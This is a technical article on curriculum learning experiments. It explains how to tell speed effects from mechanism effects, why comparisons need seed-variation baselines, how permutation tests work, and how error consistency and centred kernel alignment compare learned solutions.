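# Separating speed effects from mechanism effects in curriculum learning experiments

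## What a curriculum is, and three ways it can affect training

Curriculum learning trains a neural network on examples in a chosen order, usually easy ones first, whereas ordinary training draws examples at random from the whole collection throughout. The idea comes from human teaching, where arithmetic precedes algebra. Researchers have tried it since the early 1990s on artificial languages, photographs and text, with conflicting results. A network trained on a curriculum may score higher than one trained on shuffled data because it reached the usual solution sooner or because it reached a different one, and a single score from one point in training is not enough to tell which.

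### How a network trains

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. For a given input, such as a picture or the first words of a sentence, the weights determine the output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. The loss is a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers. Training starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps, each of which should lower the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, give the rule for a single weight, which in simplified notation is:

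wᵢ(n+1) = wᵢ(n) − ε · gᵢ(n)

Here n counts the steps, gᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to weight i, and ε is the learning rate, which scales the size of every step. A positive slope means raising the weight would raise the loss, so the minus sign moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure, computes the slope from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. An epoch is one pass through the training set. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a particular step, which researchers can test later. A run has converged once further training no longer appreciably changes its loss or test results. Every run has a seed, the number that fixes its random choices, chiefly the initial weights and the shuffle of the data.

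The slope depends on the current weights, which depend on every batch so far, so the order of the batches can affect the result. Stein and Raidl treat training as a dynamical system in which the state is the full set of weight values, a run is a trajectory through the space of possible states, and the training data are an outside condition that acts on the system. A different order of examples produces a different trajectory, but not necessarily a different endpoint.

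### Score, pace and order

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, define a curriculum by three components: a scoring function, a pacing function and an order. The scoring function assigns each example a difficulty score. One common score is the loss of an already trained reference network on the example. Another is the epoch from which a network always classifies the example correctly. A third is how reliably networks that never trained on the example predict its label. The pacing function, g(t), gives the number of sorted examples available at step t, and each batch is drawn at random from them. The order determines which examples become available first: the easiest in a curriculum, the hardest in an anti-curriculum, and a random selection in a random curriculum.

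A run of 1,000 steps with 10 examples per batch makes 10,000 draws, so shuffled training on 1,000 examples would draw each one 10 times. A pacing function might instead allow only the 250 easiest examples for the first 300 steps, the 500 easiest for the next 300, and all 1,000 for the last 400. The first stage makes 3,000 draws from 250 examples, so each is drawn 12 times on average. These examples are each drawn 6 more times in the second stage and 4 more in the third, for a total of 22. The next 250 examples are drawn 10 times each, and the hardest 500 only 4 times.

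So even this simple curriculum changes both when the network sees an example and how often it does (the example's exposure). The anti-curriculum reverses the imbalance by giving the 22 draws to the 250 hardest examples. The random curriculum gives the extra draws to an arbitrary 250 examples, so the imbalance remains but no longer depends on difficulty. Wu and colleagues warn against confusing it with shuffled training, because its training set still grows on the curriculum's schedule. This makes it a useful control, because if it brings the same gain as an easy-first curriculum, the growing set explains the gain rather than the difficulty scores.

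The scheme excludes curricula that adjust to the network's progress, because it fixes the scores before training. It also excludes curricula that do more than reorder a fixed set of examples. The experiment that started the field does not fit the scheme neatly either.

### Starting small

Elman (1993), in *Learning and development in neural networks*, trained a small recurrent network, one that receives its own previous internal state as an extra input, to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language with relative clauses. The network failed when trained on the full language from the outset but succeeded when trained in five phases, from 10,000 simple sentences through mixtures to 10,000 complex ones, an approach Elman called "starting small". Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit with similar networks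 and somewhat richer languages. Rohde and Plaut (1999), in *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence*, reported that starting small was unnecessary and that it hindered learning as the languages became more like English. Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, hypothesised that a curriculum makes training converge faster and that it leads to better local minima, sets of weights from which every small change raises the loss. They likened a curriculum to a continuation method, which solves an easy version of an optimisation problem first and then changes it in stages into the real one. In one of their tests, as Stein and Raidl recount it, a network learned to classify squares, circles and equilateral triangles before more variable rectangles, ellipses and triangles, and its accuracy on unseen shapes depended on when the switch came.

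The disagreement between Elman and Rohde and Plaut contains most of the difficulties that later experiments run into. In their 1997 study, Rohde and Plaut trained networks for 26 epochs under each of two regimens. The full-language regimen used a corpus with 75% complex sentences throughout, and the staged regimen worked up to that corpus through corpora with 0%, 25% and 50%. They ran 20 networks per regimen on each of six grammars, 240 runs in all. Full-language training gave lower error overall, and the staged regimen did better on none of the six grammars. They then looked for a case in which starting small would help and found one, a corpus of only complex sentences whose relative clauses had no bearing on the main clause.

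They also tried learning settings close to Elman's. Full-language training still did better, with a squared error of 0.088 against 0.107. But full-language networks with Rohde and Plaut's own settings had reached 0.0042 on the same kind of grammar. The settings changed the error about twentyfold, while order changed it by about a fifth. This makes poor settings a serious alternative to order as the explanation for Elman's failure. It does not prove that they caused it, and Elman reported the same failure under several learning rates, architectures and starting weights.

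Exposure is another possible explanation. Over Elman's five phases, half of the sentences were complex. By Rohde and Plaut's account, the network that failed had trained on a corpus in which 75% were, so the two networks differed in the mix of sentences as well as in their order. Elman's second version of the experiment partly addresses this. He used the full language throughout but wiped the network's memory every three or four words at first, then at longer intervals, and this also worked. Yet his own explanation is that the wiping left only short stretches of text to learn from, which again means a larger share of simple material.

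### Speed, route and mechanism

Write S(t) for the state of the shuffled run at step t and C(t) for the state of the curriculum run. Order has a pure speed effect if

C(t) = S(f(t))

for some increasing function f. The curriculum run at step t then behaves like the shuffled run at step f(t), and order has done no more than change the clock. With f(t) = 2t, the curriculum run goes through the same states in half the steps. If f(t) lies below t, the curriculum slows training down. The function may also start below t and rise above it later, in which case the curriculum run falls behind before it pulls ahead. For both runs to finish in the same place f has to grow without limit, because a run whose f levels off is stuck partway.

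In practice, "state" here means whatever set of measurements the researchers choose, such as the loss, the accuracy on several kinds of example, and perhaps some description of the internal activity. It cannot mean the exact weights, because two runs that draw different batches never have identical weights, even if both use shuffled data. A speed effect is therefore always relative to the chosen measurements.

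A route effect is present when no single f works because the curriculum run passes through combinations of skills that the shuffled run never shows, but both runs end with the same solution. In a mechanism effect, the final solutions also differ, and the difference remains after both runs have converged and is larger than a change of seed alone would produce. Mechanism here means the internal computation that produces the trained network's outputs, not the accuracy of those outputs. One curriculum can have both a speed effect and a mechanism effect, for instance by quickly reaching an unusual solution.

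The early papers make claims of all these kinds without separating them. Elman argued for a mechanism effect, in which simple sentences commit the network to basic distinctions, such as noun versus verb and singular versus plural, and so confine all later learning to a small region of possible solutions that contains the right one. Rohde and Plaut proposed nearly the opposite, that simple sentences let the network develop inefficient internal representations, which it then has to restructure when complex sentences arrive. That would be a route effect if the restructuring succeeds and a mechanism effect if it fails. Bengio and colleagues hypothesised faster convergence, which appears to be a speed effect, and a "better minimum", which would be a mechanism effect provided that the shuffled run could not have reached an equally good solution with more training.

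The clearest small example of a mechanism effect in this literature comes from Elman himself, and in it starting small does harm. The exclusive-or function takes two binary inputs and returns 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. Suppose training withholds the pattern (1, 1), whose correct output is 0, until late. The other three patterns are also consistent with "or", which returns 1 whenever at least one input is 1, and the network typically learns "or" from them. When the missing pattern finally appears, the network fails to adjust. More training steps do not help, so a speed effect cannot explain the result.

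### Equal steps, equal loss, convergence

There are three natural moments at which to compare a curriculum run with a shuffled one, and they answer different questions.

A practitioner can compare runs at equal steps to decide which to prefer on a fixed budget. If the runs differ, the comparison is nearly useless for determining whether the curriculum changed the mechanism, since a speed effect, a route effect or a mechanism effect could each produce the difference. Most papers report this comparison because it needs no extra work.

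A matched-loss comparison pairs checkpoints at which the two runs have the same loss, regardless of step count. If the runs still differ, say because one has better grammar and the other a better vocabulary, then the effect is more than speed. Matching loss partway through training cannot show whether the difference will last. Both losses have to be measured on one fixed test set that neither run trains on, because early in a curriculum the network trains only on easy examples, so its training loss can be low even if it has made little progress.

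Comparing runs at convergence tests whether a difference lasts, but it doesn't show the path each run took, so a pure speed effect, a route effect and no effect look alike. Convergence is also hard to establish. A flat loss curve may be a plateau that ends 10,000 steps later, and many training schedules shrink the learning rate to zero by the last step, which stops the weights wherever they are. A more convincing test is to give the slower run two or three times as many steps, on its own schedule, and check whether the gap closes.

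Researchers don't usually measure speed and final accuracy separately. Hacohen and Weinshall (2019) did in *On The Power of Curriculum Learning in Training Deep Networks*, and reported gains in both. A gain in final accuracy is only a possible mechanism effect until someone shows that longer shuffled training does not reach the same accuracy.

### Plotting one skill against another

Suppose a network is learning verb agreement, and researchers test two skills at each saved checkpoint: agreement in simple sentences and agreement across a relative clause. The table gives made-up accuracies in per cent, with the simple skill first, for a shuffled run and three curriculum runs, one for each kind of effect.

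| Step | Shuffled | Speed effect | Route effect | Mechanism effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40, 10 | 60, 20 | 70, 10 | 70, 10 |
| 2,000 | 60, 20 | 80, 45 | 90, 15 | 90, 15 |
| 4,000 | 80, 45 | 95, 80 | 95, 40 | 96, 30 |
| 8,000 | 95, 80 | 98, 95 | 97, 80 | 98, 55 |
| 16,000 | 98, 95 | 98, 95 | 98, 95 | 98, 60 |
| 32,000 | 98, 95 | 98, 95 | 98, 95 | 98, 60 |

At step 2,000 all three curriculum runs differ from the shuffled run, but we can't tell from that row which kind of effect is responsible. We can instead compare runs at matched loss, using the mean of the two accuracies as a stand-in for the loss. The shuffled run has a mean of 40% at step 2,000, with accuracies of 60% and 20%. The speed-effect run has the same mean and the same two accuracies at step 1,000. The route-effect run also has a mean of 40% at step 1,000, but its accuracies are 70% and 10%. Speeding up or slowing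 down the shuffled run could not produce this different balance of skills.

A plot does this for all checkpoints at once, with the simple skill on the horizontal axis, the relative-clause skill on the vertical axis, and one point per checkpoint. Training time is not shown. The shuffled run traces a curve from (40, 10) through (60, 20), (80, 45) and (95, 80) to (98, 95). Every point of the speed-effect run lies on this curve, but further along it than the shuffled run's point at the same step. The route-effect run leaves the curve. At step 2,000 it has 90% on simple sentences and 15% on relative clauses, while the shuffled curve has roughly 68% on relative clauses at the same simple skill. The shuffled run reaches that simple skill at about step 6,700 and that relative-clause skill at about step 1,500, so no single f fits both. The route-effect run rejoins the curve at the end. The mechanism-effect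 run leaves the curve at the same place but ends at (98, 60) and stays there however long training continues.

The method has limits. Runs vary from seed to seed, so the shuffled baseline is a band of curves, and a curriculum run has to fall outside that band to show a mechanism effect. If the two skills depend closely on each other, every run will trace nearly the same curve regardless of data order. Once one skill is near its ceiling, the curve becomes almost vertical and noise hides small differences in that skill. Two runs that share a curve for these two skills may also differ on a third, unmeasured skill.

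### Why a short budget makes speed look like accuracy

A pure speed effect leaves the converged accuracy unchanged, but most experiments stop after a budget of T steps, whether or not training has converged. If a(t) is the accuracy of the shuffled run at step t, the curriculum run has accuracy a(f(t)) at the same step, and the gap at the end of the budget is a(f(T)) − a(T). When the curriculum is faster, f(t) > t, so the gap is positive while accuracy is still rising. It disappears as both runs level off.

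The gap can be large. Suppose accuracy approaches 100% along the curve a(t) = 1 − e^(−t/τ), where τ sets the time scale of learning, and the curriculum doubles the speed, so that f(t) = 2t. The gap is then e^(−T/τ) − e^(−2T/τ). It peaks when T is about 0.7τ, where the shuffled run has 50% accuracy and the curriculum run has 75%. By T = 5τ, it has shrunk to 0.7 of a percentage point. The same curriculum therefore gives a 25-point improvement in an experiment that stops at 0.7τ and a null result in one that stops at 5τ. Wu and colleagues saw this pattern in their 25,000-model comparison on images. Easy-first ordering had an advantage at 352 and 1,760 steps but none at 17,600, though a route effect could also produce this pattern.

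*On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* (2023) summarises part of Rohde and Plaut's case against Elman as the argument that the earlier studies may have stopped training the full-language networks too early. If so, the networks that Elman thought were incapable of learning the language were only slow to learn it.

The budget can also hide a curriculum's advantage. Bengio and colleagues trained a language model first on text with only the 5,000 most frequent words, then the 10,000 most frequent, and so on. *On the effect of curriculum learning with developmental data for grammar acquisition* reports that the random baseline had the better loss at first and the curriculum overtook it later. This doesn't prove that the two runs were heading for different solutions, because an f that starts below t and ends above it would produce the same crossing.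 Ruling that out would require training the baseline until it stopped improving and checking whether its loss stayed above the curriculum's.

### How much sameness

Whether two runs reach "the same solution" depends on the standard used to compare them. The weakest standard is equal accuracy. Two networks that are both right 90% of the time meet it even if they fail on entirely different examples. A stricter standard is equal predictions, meaning that both networks give the same answer to each test example, including the ones they get wrong. A still stricter one is equal behaviour on kinds of input that appear in neither the training set nor the usual test set. The strictest of these standards is equal internal computation.

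A toy problem from Elman shows how the levels differ. Three strings of six bits belong to class 1 (101101, 000000 and 001100) and three to class 0 (010110, 111011 and 000111). At least three rules fit all six. Class 1 could be the strings that read the same in both directions, those with an even number of ones, or those with a 0 in fifth position. Three networks that had each learned a different rule would have perfect accuracy and identical predictions on the data. On the new string 011101, the symmetry network would output 0 and the other two would output 1. Distinguishing those two takes another string, such as 100000, which the even-count rule puts in class 0 and the fifth-position rule puts in class 1.

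Two networks must compute differently if they disagree on some input, but they may do so even if they agree on all 64 possible strings. For example, one network could find out whether the number of ones is even by counting them, while another could keep a single bit and flip it at each 1, and their outputs would always match. Requiring equal weights is too strict a test of whether two networks compute the same way, because renumbering a network's internal units changes its list of weights but not its computation.

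Even with good tools for measuring similarity, differences inside two networks are hard to attribute to training order if the networks also differ in accuracy. Elman compared the internal activity of a network that had learned his language with that of one that had failed. The successful network represented number, verb type and depth of embedding along distinct directions, while the other's activity was noisier and less organized. Because the networks differed so much in accuracy, the comparison shows what success looked like in this task, but not how order affects the computation of two networks that perform equally well.

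A claim about mechanism therefore has to specify the level it applies to. "The curriculum made no difference to the final solution" may mean only that the test accuracies were equal, and networks with equal test accuracy can treat unfamiliar inputs quite differently. The exclusive-or network that trained without its fourth pattern agrees with a correct one on three of the four inputs, so a test set of only those three would have shown no effect of order.

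## How much networks differ when only the random seed changes

When two networks treat unfamiliar inputs differently, a curriculum is not necessarily the cause, because two networks trained on shuffled data with different seeds can differ in the same way.

### Why a claim about order needs a baseline

Training again with a new seed changes the final network. A curriculum run also sees different batches than the shuffled run it is compared with, so the two networks would differ even if the difficulty of the examples had no influence. Comparing one run of each kind can't separate this ordinary difference from one caused by difficulty. Researchers can therefore attribute a difference to the order of the examples only if curriculum networks differ more from shuffled networks than shuffled networks differ from each other.

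The first premise is empirical, and how far it holds depends on what is measured. Test accuracy often hardly changes between seeds, even though the answers to individual questions change a lot. The baseline therefore has to use the same measurement as the claim. For example, a seed spread of 0.2 points in accuracy can't serve as the baseline for a claim about which rule the networks use.

With enough runs in each arm (the set of runs that share a training rule), a shift in the average can be convincing even if every curriculum run falls within the shuffled band. A curriculum can also change the outcome without producing a new kind of network. If 1 in 10 shuffled runs finds an unusual solution and 6 in 10 curriculum runs do, the order has changed how often training finds that solution, even if every solution in the curriculum arm also occurs in the shuffled arm.

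### Initial weights, shuffles and rounding

Researchers can set separate seeds for the initial weights and the order of the training data, then change one seed at a time. Training some networks also involves other random choices, such as which units to switch off at each step.

Hardware adds variation even if every seed stays the same. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 if we add from left to right, because each step rounds back down, but 1.01 if we add the two small numbers first. A graphics processor divides long sums among many small units and may combine their partial results in a different order each time. These differences can grow. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues,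 2024) cites two earlier studies in which changing a single bit of the initial weights made networks end up far apart.

It is not settled whether initial weights or batch order affects performance more. Banerjee and colleagues cite one study that found a larger effect from initial weights and another that found the opposite.

### The same network, fine-tuned hundreds of times

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) made an early large attempt to separate the effects of the two seeds, one for the initial weights and one for the order of the training data. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, they took BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a small labelled data set for one task. Only the 2,048 weights of the new final layer, out of 340 million in total, started at random. They ran every combination of 25 weight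 seeds and 25 order seeds on three small data sets, and every combination of 15 and 15 on a larger one, for a total of 2,100 runs.

For each weight seed, the standard deviation of the scores was calculated across all the order seeds, and the results were averaged over the weight seeds. The same was done for each order seed, with the standard deviation taken across the weight seeds and averaged over the order seeds. A perfect score is 1.

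| Runs compared | Paraphrase | Entailment | Acceptability | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.0028 |
| Same initial weights, different orders | 0.058 | 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.0028 |
| Same order, different initial weights | 0.059 | 0.067 | 0.095 | 0.0024 |

Fixing either seed removes little of the spread. If the two seeds contributed equally and independently, fixing one would cut the standard deviation by about 29%, but the largest cut in the table is 14%. Much of the variation seems to come from the combination of initial weights and data order, so a shuffle that works well for one set of initial weights may not work well for another.

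Dodge and colleagues also argue that some seeds are better than others, because the best and worst seeds differ significantly on every task. I would discount part of this evidence, because the best and worst of 25 equally good seeds would still typically differ with a p-value of around 0.01, since they are picked as the extremes. Five of the eight p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.033, roughly what selection alone would give. Two are far smaller, for initial weights on the paraphrase task and for data order on the sentiment task. A better argument that some weight seeds are better than others is that one of them came first on two tasks, second on another and third on the last.

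On the paraphrase and entailment tasks, the scores had two peaks. The lower peak consisted of runs that had failed to learn and scored close to a network that always gives the most common answer, so the two peaks are not evidence of two different solutions.

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the final layer's initial weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy on the standard test stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on challenge pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "the judge thanked the actor" and "the actor thanked the judge", where the first sentence does not imply the second. An experimenter who compared one network fine-tuned with a curriculum to one fine-tuned without could therefore mistake a 50-point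 difference between seeds for an effect of the curriculum. Fine-tuning runs can also fall into separate clusters in weight space.

### Fifty language models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning starts every run from the same trained network and lasts only a few epochs, so it may be a poor guide to training from random weights. For *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new language models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. With the five existing models, this gives ten seeds per size. Each run lasted 143,000 steps and produced 154 checkpoints. Changing the seed changed the initial weights and the data order together. The training sequences themselves also differed somewhat between runs, because the software shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences.

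Training was mostly consistent across seeds. For networks of the same size, accuracy rose at about the same time and to about the same level. Van der Wal and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the networks' internal activity, which recovered parts of speech, names and other linguistic information about equally well across seeds. This doesn't establish that the networks store the information in the same way, because the study directly compared internal directions only between successive checkpoints of the same run.

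The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement at chance level. On two sets of science questions, kappa between seeds peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If chance agreement is 25%, as on a four-choice test with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. The early peak is probably not a sign of shared knowledge. The researchers suspect that all the models were at first choosing the same wrong answers.

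The runs also show how much the speed of training varies between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their size and variance, then fitted a statistical model that divides training into five states. In networks with 14 million weights, the second change of state came at about step 38,000, with a spread between seeds of 3,500 steps, so a single curriculum run that reached it 2,000 steps earlier would be within the normal variation. In networks with 410 million weights, the first change came at about step 18,000, with a spread of 22,600 steps even after the two worst runs were excluded. A single run at that size could hardly show a speed effect on this measure.

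The only outliers were the runs with seeds 3 and 4 at the largest size. Their loss spiked, their accuracy dropped, and their weights had left the usual sequence of states long before their scores got worse. The researchers identified them by looking for final scores more than two standard deviations from the mean, a crude rule with only ten runs. If eight runs scored the same and two were equally bad, the bad runs would raise the standard deviation enough to go undetected. The loss spikes and state sequences are further evidence that seeds 3 and 4 were outliers.

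A newer study of these models varies the two seeds separately. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, score a batch by how much closer its update brings the weights to their final values:

contribution at step t = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²

Here θₜ stands for all the weights at step t and θ* for the weights at the end of the same run. Using an approximate version of the measure for single examples, they tracked which subjects were common among the top and bottom 5% of examples during training. At 160 million weights, three runs that differed only in initial weights gave very similar curves. Three runs that differed only in data order showed the same broad pattern, but one deviated somewhat in the bottom 5%.

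This is weak evidence that order matters more than initial weights, because it rests on one odd curve out of three and a comparison by eye. The measure also scores each run against its own endpoint, so it describes the course of training but not whether the endpoints differ. The same study does show a difference larger than the seed baseline. Science and technology texts became more common among the least helpful examples as the 160-million-weight models trained, whereas in the 410-million-weight models they were common early and then declined. This contrast held across seeds, except in one of the outlier runs.

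### What to hold fixed

A curriculum experiment can't use the same data order in every arm, because order is the variable under study. Researchers can start a curriculum run and a shuffled run from the same initial weights, then repeat the pair from new ones, since a result from one set of initial weights may not hold for another. Both arms should use the same hardware and software. Repeating one run with every seed unchanged will show how much rounding contributes to the differences between runs.

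The precision gained by starting both arms from the same weights depends on how long those weights continue to affect training. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, varied the scale of the initial weights in image classifiers. Under plain stochastic gradient descent with a low learning rate, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, and training for 5,000 epochs left the gap essentially unchanged. The gap was 4.3 points with Adam, a method that adapts the step size for each weight, and disappeared with a well-tuned standard recipe. These are effects of scale averaged over ten seeds, so they don't measure the lasting effect of a particular seed. But they suggest that sharing initial weights will reduce noise more in some set-ups than in others, and that both arms need the same scale.

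The baseline has to match the comparison. Suppose each curriculum run shares its initial weights with a shuffled run, but the baseline compares shuffled runs with different initial weights. The baseline pairs then differ in both weights and data order, while the curriculum pairs differ only in data order. This makes the baseline variation too large and can hide a real effect of the curriculum. The baseline should instead compare runs that start from the same weights and use different shuffles.

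### One effect that survives a change of seed and one that doesn't

In *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained language models for 500 steps on artificial bracket sequences before 10,000 steps on ordinary text. Earlier work had credited this warm-up with teaching models a disposition towards grammar. The warm-up adds material instead of reordering a fixed set, but its effect must still be compared with the variation between random seeds, just as an effect of order must.

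The researchers could run most configurations only once. For one configuration with 3 billion weights, they trained three seeds with the warm-up and three without, changing both the initial weights and the data order between seeds. The scores in the table were calculated by adding each reported change to its baseline. The general score is an average over ten tests, and the grammar score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model prefers the grammatical one.

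| Seed | General, no warm-up | General, warm-up | Grammar, no warm-up | Grammar, warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.3 | 56.2 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| 2 | 54.0 | 55.9 | 80.2 | 80.3 |
| 3 | 54.5 | 56.2 | 81.3 | 82.2 |

Across the three seeds, the general gain is 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. The grammar effect is −0.3, +0.1 and +0.9, so a team that ran only the first seed could have reported slight harm, and one that ran only the third could have reported a benefit. Scores on a test of recalling a list of nouns from earlier in the text, which is central to the researchers' explanation of the general gain, also got worse for one seed. They base that explanation on their wider set of models and data mixtures instead.

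The choice of checkpoint also adds noise. Yamaguchi and colleagues compared the grammar effect at the last step with its average over the second half of training for 12 combinations of model size and data, and the sign differed in six. In one case, the effect was a gain of 2.93 points at the last step but a loss of 0.28 on average. The effect on general scores never changed sign.

### The permutation test

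A permutation test turns the comparison with the seed baseline into a number. It starts from a distance between two networks, such as the share of test questions they answer differently, and calculates

D = mean distance between arms − mean distance within arms.

If training with a curriculum makes no difference, any other assignment of the labels to the same runs was equally likely to give a large D. So we compute D for every possible split of the runs into two groups, and the p-value is the share of splits whose D is at least as large as the observed D.

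We treat the six networks in the table as independent for now and use the difference in score as the distance between two networks. On the general tests, the nine distances between arms average 1.83 points and the six within arms average 0.27, so D is about 1.57. On grammar, the averages are 1.12 and 1.47, so D is negative, meaning that networks in different arms are closer together on average than networks in the same arm.

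There are 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three. On grammar, all 20 splits give a D at least as large as the real one, so p = 1. On the general tests, only the real split and the same split with its labels swapped give a D that large, so p = 2/20, or 0.10. That is the smallest p-value the test can give with three runs per arm, however large the effect.

Each warm-up run started from the same random weights as its partner, so these six runs are not really independent. Strictly, the test can then swap labels only within pairs. Three pairs allow 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements, so the smallest possible p-value rises to 0.25.

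| Runs per arm | Splits, independent runs | Smallest p | Arrangements, paired runs | Smallest p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 | 8 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 | 16 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 32 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 | 64 | 0.031 |

Pairing reduces noise, but the test needs more runs before it can reach the conventional 0.05 threshold. A paired t-test on the three general gains would give p of about 0.001, but it assumes that such gains follow a normal distribution, which three values can't confirm. Researchers who predict the direction of a change in score beforehand can use the signed difference instead of D. The twin then no longer counts, so the smallest possible p-value halves.

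When the arms are unequal, swapping the labels doesn't produce another split of the same sizes. Three curriculum runs and seven shuffled runs can be split in 120 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about 0.008, the same as with five runs in each arm. This makes public sets of shuffled runs useful. Someone who could match the code, data and hardware of PolyPythias would already have ten baseline runs at each model size.

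The 15 distances among six runs come from only six networks, and one odd network affects five of the distances, so treating them as 15 independent observations is a mistake, though a common one. Adding test questions measures each network more precisely but doesn't increase the number of networks. D can rise when a curriculum shifts all the runs or when it makes them more variable. A small p-value doesn't show which happened, so the two within-arm averages are worth reporting separately. Someone who tries many curricula and tests the best one also has to correct for the search.

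### Rare outcomes need many more seeds

Averages are a poor tool when a curriculum changes how often an uncommon solution appears. Suppose networks reach one of two solutions, with distance 0 between networks of the same kind and 1 between networks of different kinds. If the unusual solution has probability p in one arm and q in the other, and the arms are equally large, the expected value of D works out as

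p + q − 2pq − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)².

If a curriculum quadruples the rate from 5% to 20%, the expected D is only 0.0225, while complete separation gives a D of 1.

Counting the outcomes directly is better, but it still takes many runs. An outcome that occurs in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in any of five runs, and it takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it doesn't appear in five runs, its true rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Detecting a rise from 5% to 20% with the conventional 80% power takes about 75 runs per arm.

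Two of the ten largest models in PolyPythias trained badly. If ten curriculum runs at that size had all trained well, that would still be too few runs to show that the curriculum prevents failures. With two failures among 20 runs, chance alone would put both in the shuffled arm 24% of the time.

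## Telling two learned solutions apart by behaviour and representation

The permutation test works with any distance between two networks, so the choice of distance determines what a significant result means. Researchers can compare the networks' answers, compare their internal activity, or interfere with that activity and see what changes. Each method can miss a difference between solutions, and some can show a difference even when the networks solve the task in the same way.

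### Agreement on individual errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, compare networks by which items they get wrong. Their measure, error consistency, is the same Cohen's kappa that Van der Wal and colleagues calculated between seeds, κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement), applied only to whether each answer is right or wrong. Observed agreement is the share of items that both networks get right or both get wrong. Expected agreement is that share for two independent networks with accuracies p₁ and p₂, which is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Two networks at 90% accuracy would agree on 82% of items by chance (both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%). If they actually agree on 94%, κ is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.67. On a test of 1,000 items, each network then makes 100 errors, and they share 70 of them, compared with 10 expected by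 chance.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, show that when two networks are equally accurate, κ is the share of results that one would have to copy from the other, with independent answers on the rest, to produce the observed agreement. They also show that unequal accuracies limit how high κ can go. A network at 80% and one at 90% can agree on at most 90% of items, and they would agree on 74% by chance, so κ cannot exceed 0.62. If exactly one network is perfect, κ is 0 whatever the other's accuracy, and if both are perfect, it is undefined. Estimates of κ are also noisy, with a 95% confidence interval about 0.2 wide for 400 items and a true κ of 0.5.

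Geirhos and colleagues call consistent errors a necessary but not sufficient condition for a shared strategy. Quicksort and Mergesort, for example, always return the same sorted list but use different procedures. A high error consistency (κ) is therefore weak evidence that two models share a strategy, and two image classifiers of different designs, one with 121 layers and one with 18, reached a κ of 0.793. A low κ is evidence that training order had an effect only if it is below the baseline κ between runs that differ only in random seed.

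### Inputs on which two rules disagree

If two rules give different answers on only 1 in 100 items of an ordinary test set, the accuracy of networks that follow different rules can differ by at most one percentage point. A rule-separating test contains only items on which the rules disagree. The experimenter records each rule's answer to every item, then counts how many of a network's answers match the first rule, the second, or neither.

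Geirhos and colleagues used 1,280 pictures that each combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, so a classifier that relies on shape must answer differently from one that relies on texture. McCoy, Min and Linzen tested their fine-tuned networks in the same way, using sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped.

A clear result here is strong evidence that two networks compute differently, but the test covers only the rules somebody thought of. Also, when a test has only two possible answers, a network that guesses will match each rule half the time, which looks like a mixture of both rules.

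### Centred kernel alignment

To compare a layer of one network with a layer of another, researchers run both networks on the same n examples and record the activity of every unit. The numbering of the units is arbitrary, so a unit-by-unit comparison is useless. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), compares how each layer arranges the examples relative to one another. Let X hold the first layer's activity, with a row per example and a column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean, and let Y do the same for the second. The tables K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ then give the similarity of every pair of examples in each layer, and

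CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

The score runs from 0 to 1. Renumbering the units or multiplying all activity by the same factor leaves it unchanged. Making one feature stronger relative to another changes it, even if the network's outputs stay the same.

Suppose two networks each have one unit for each of two independent features, A and B. The first network's A unit is then replaced with m copies, as is the second network's B unit, and the outgoing weights of the copies are divided by m. Both networks' outputs stay the same, but the CKA between them becomes 2m / (m² + 1), which is 0.47 for four copies and 0.02 for a hundred. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves more generally that duplication alone can push CKA towards zero for networks that compute the same function.

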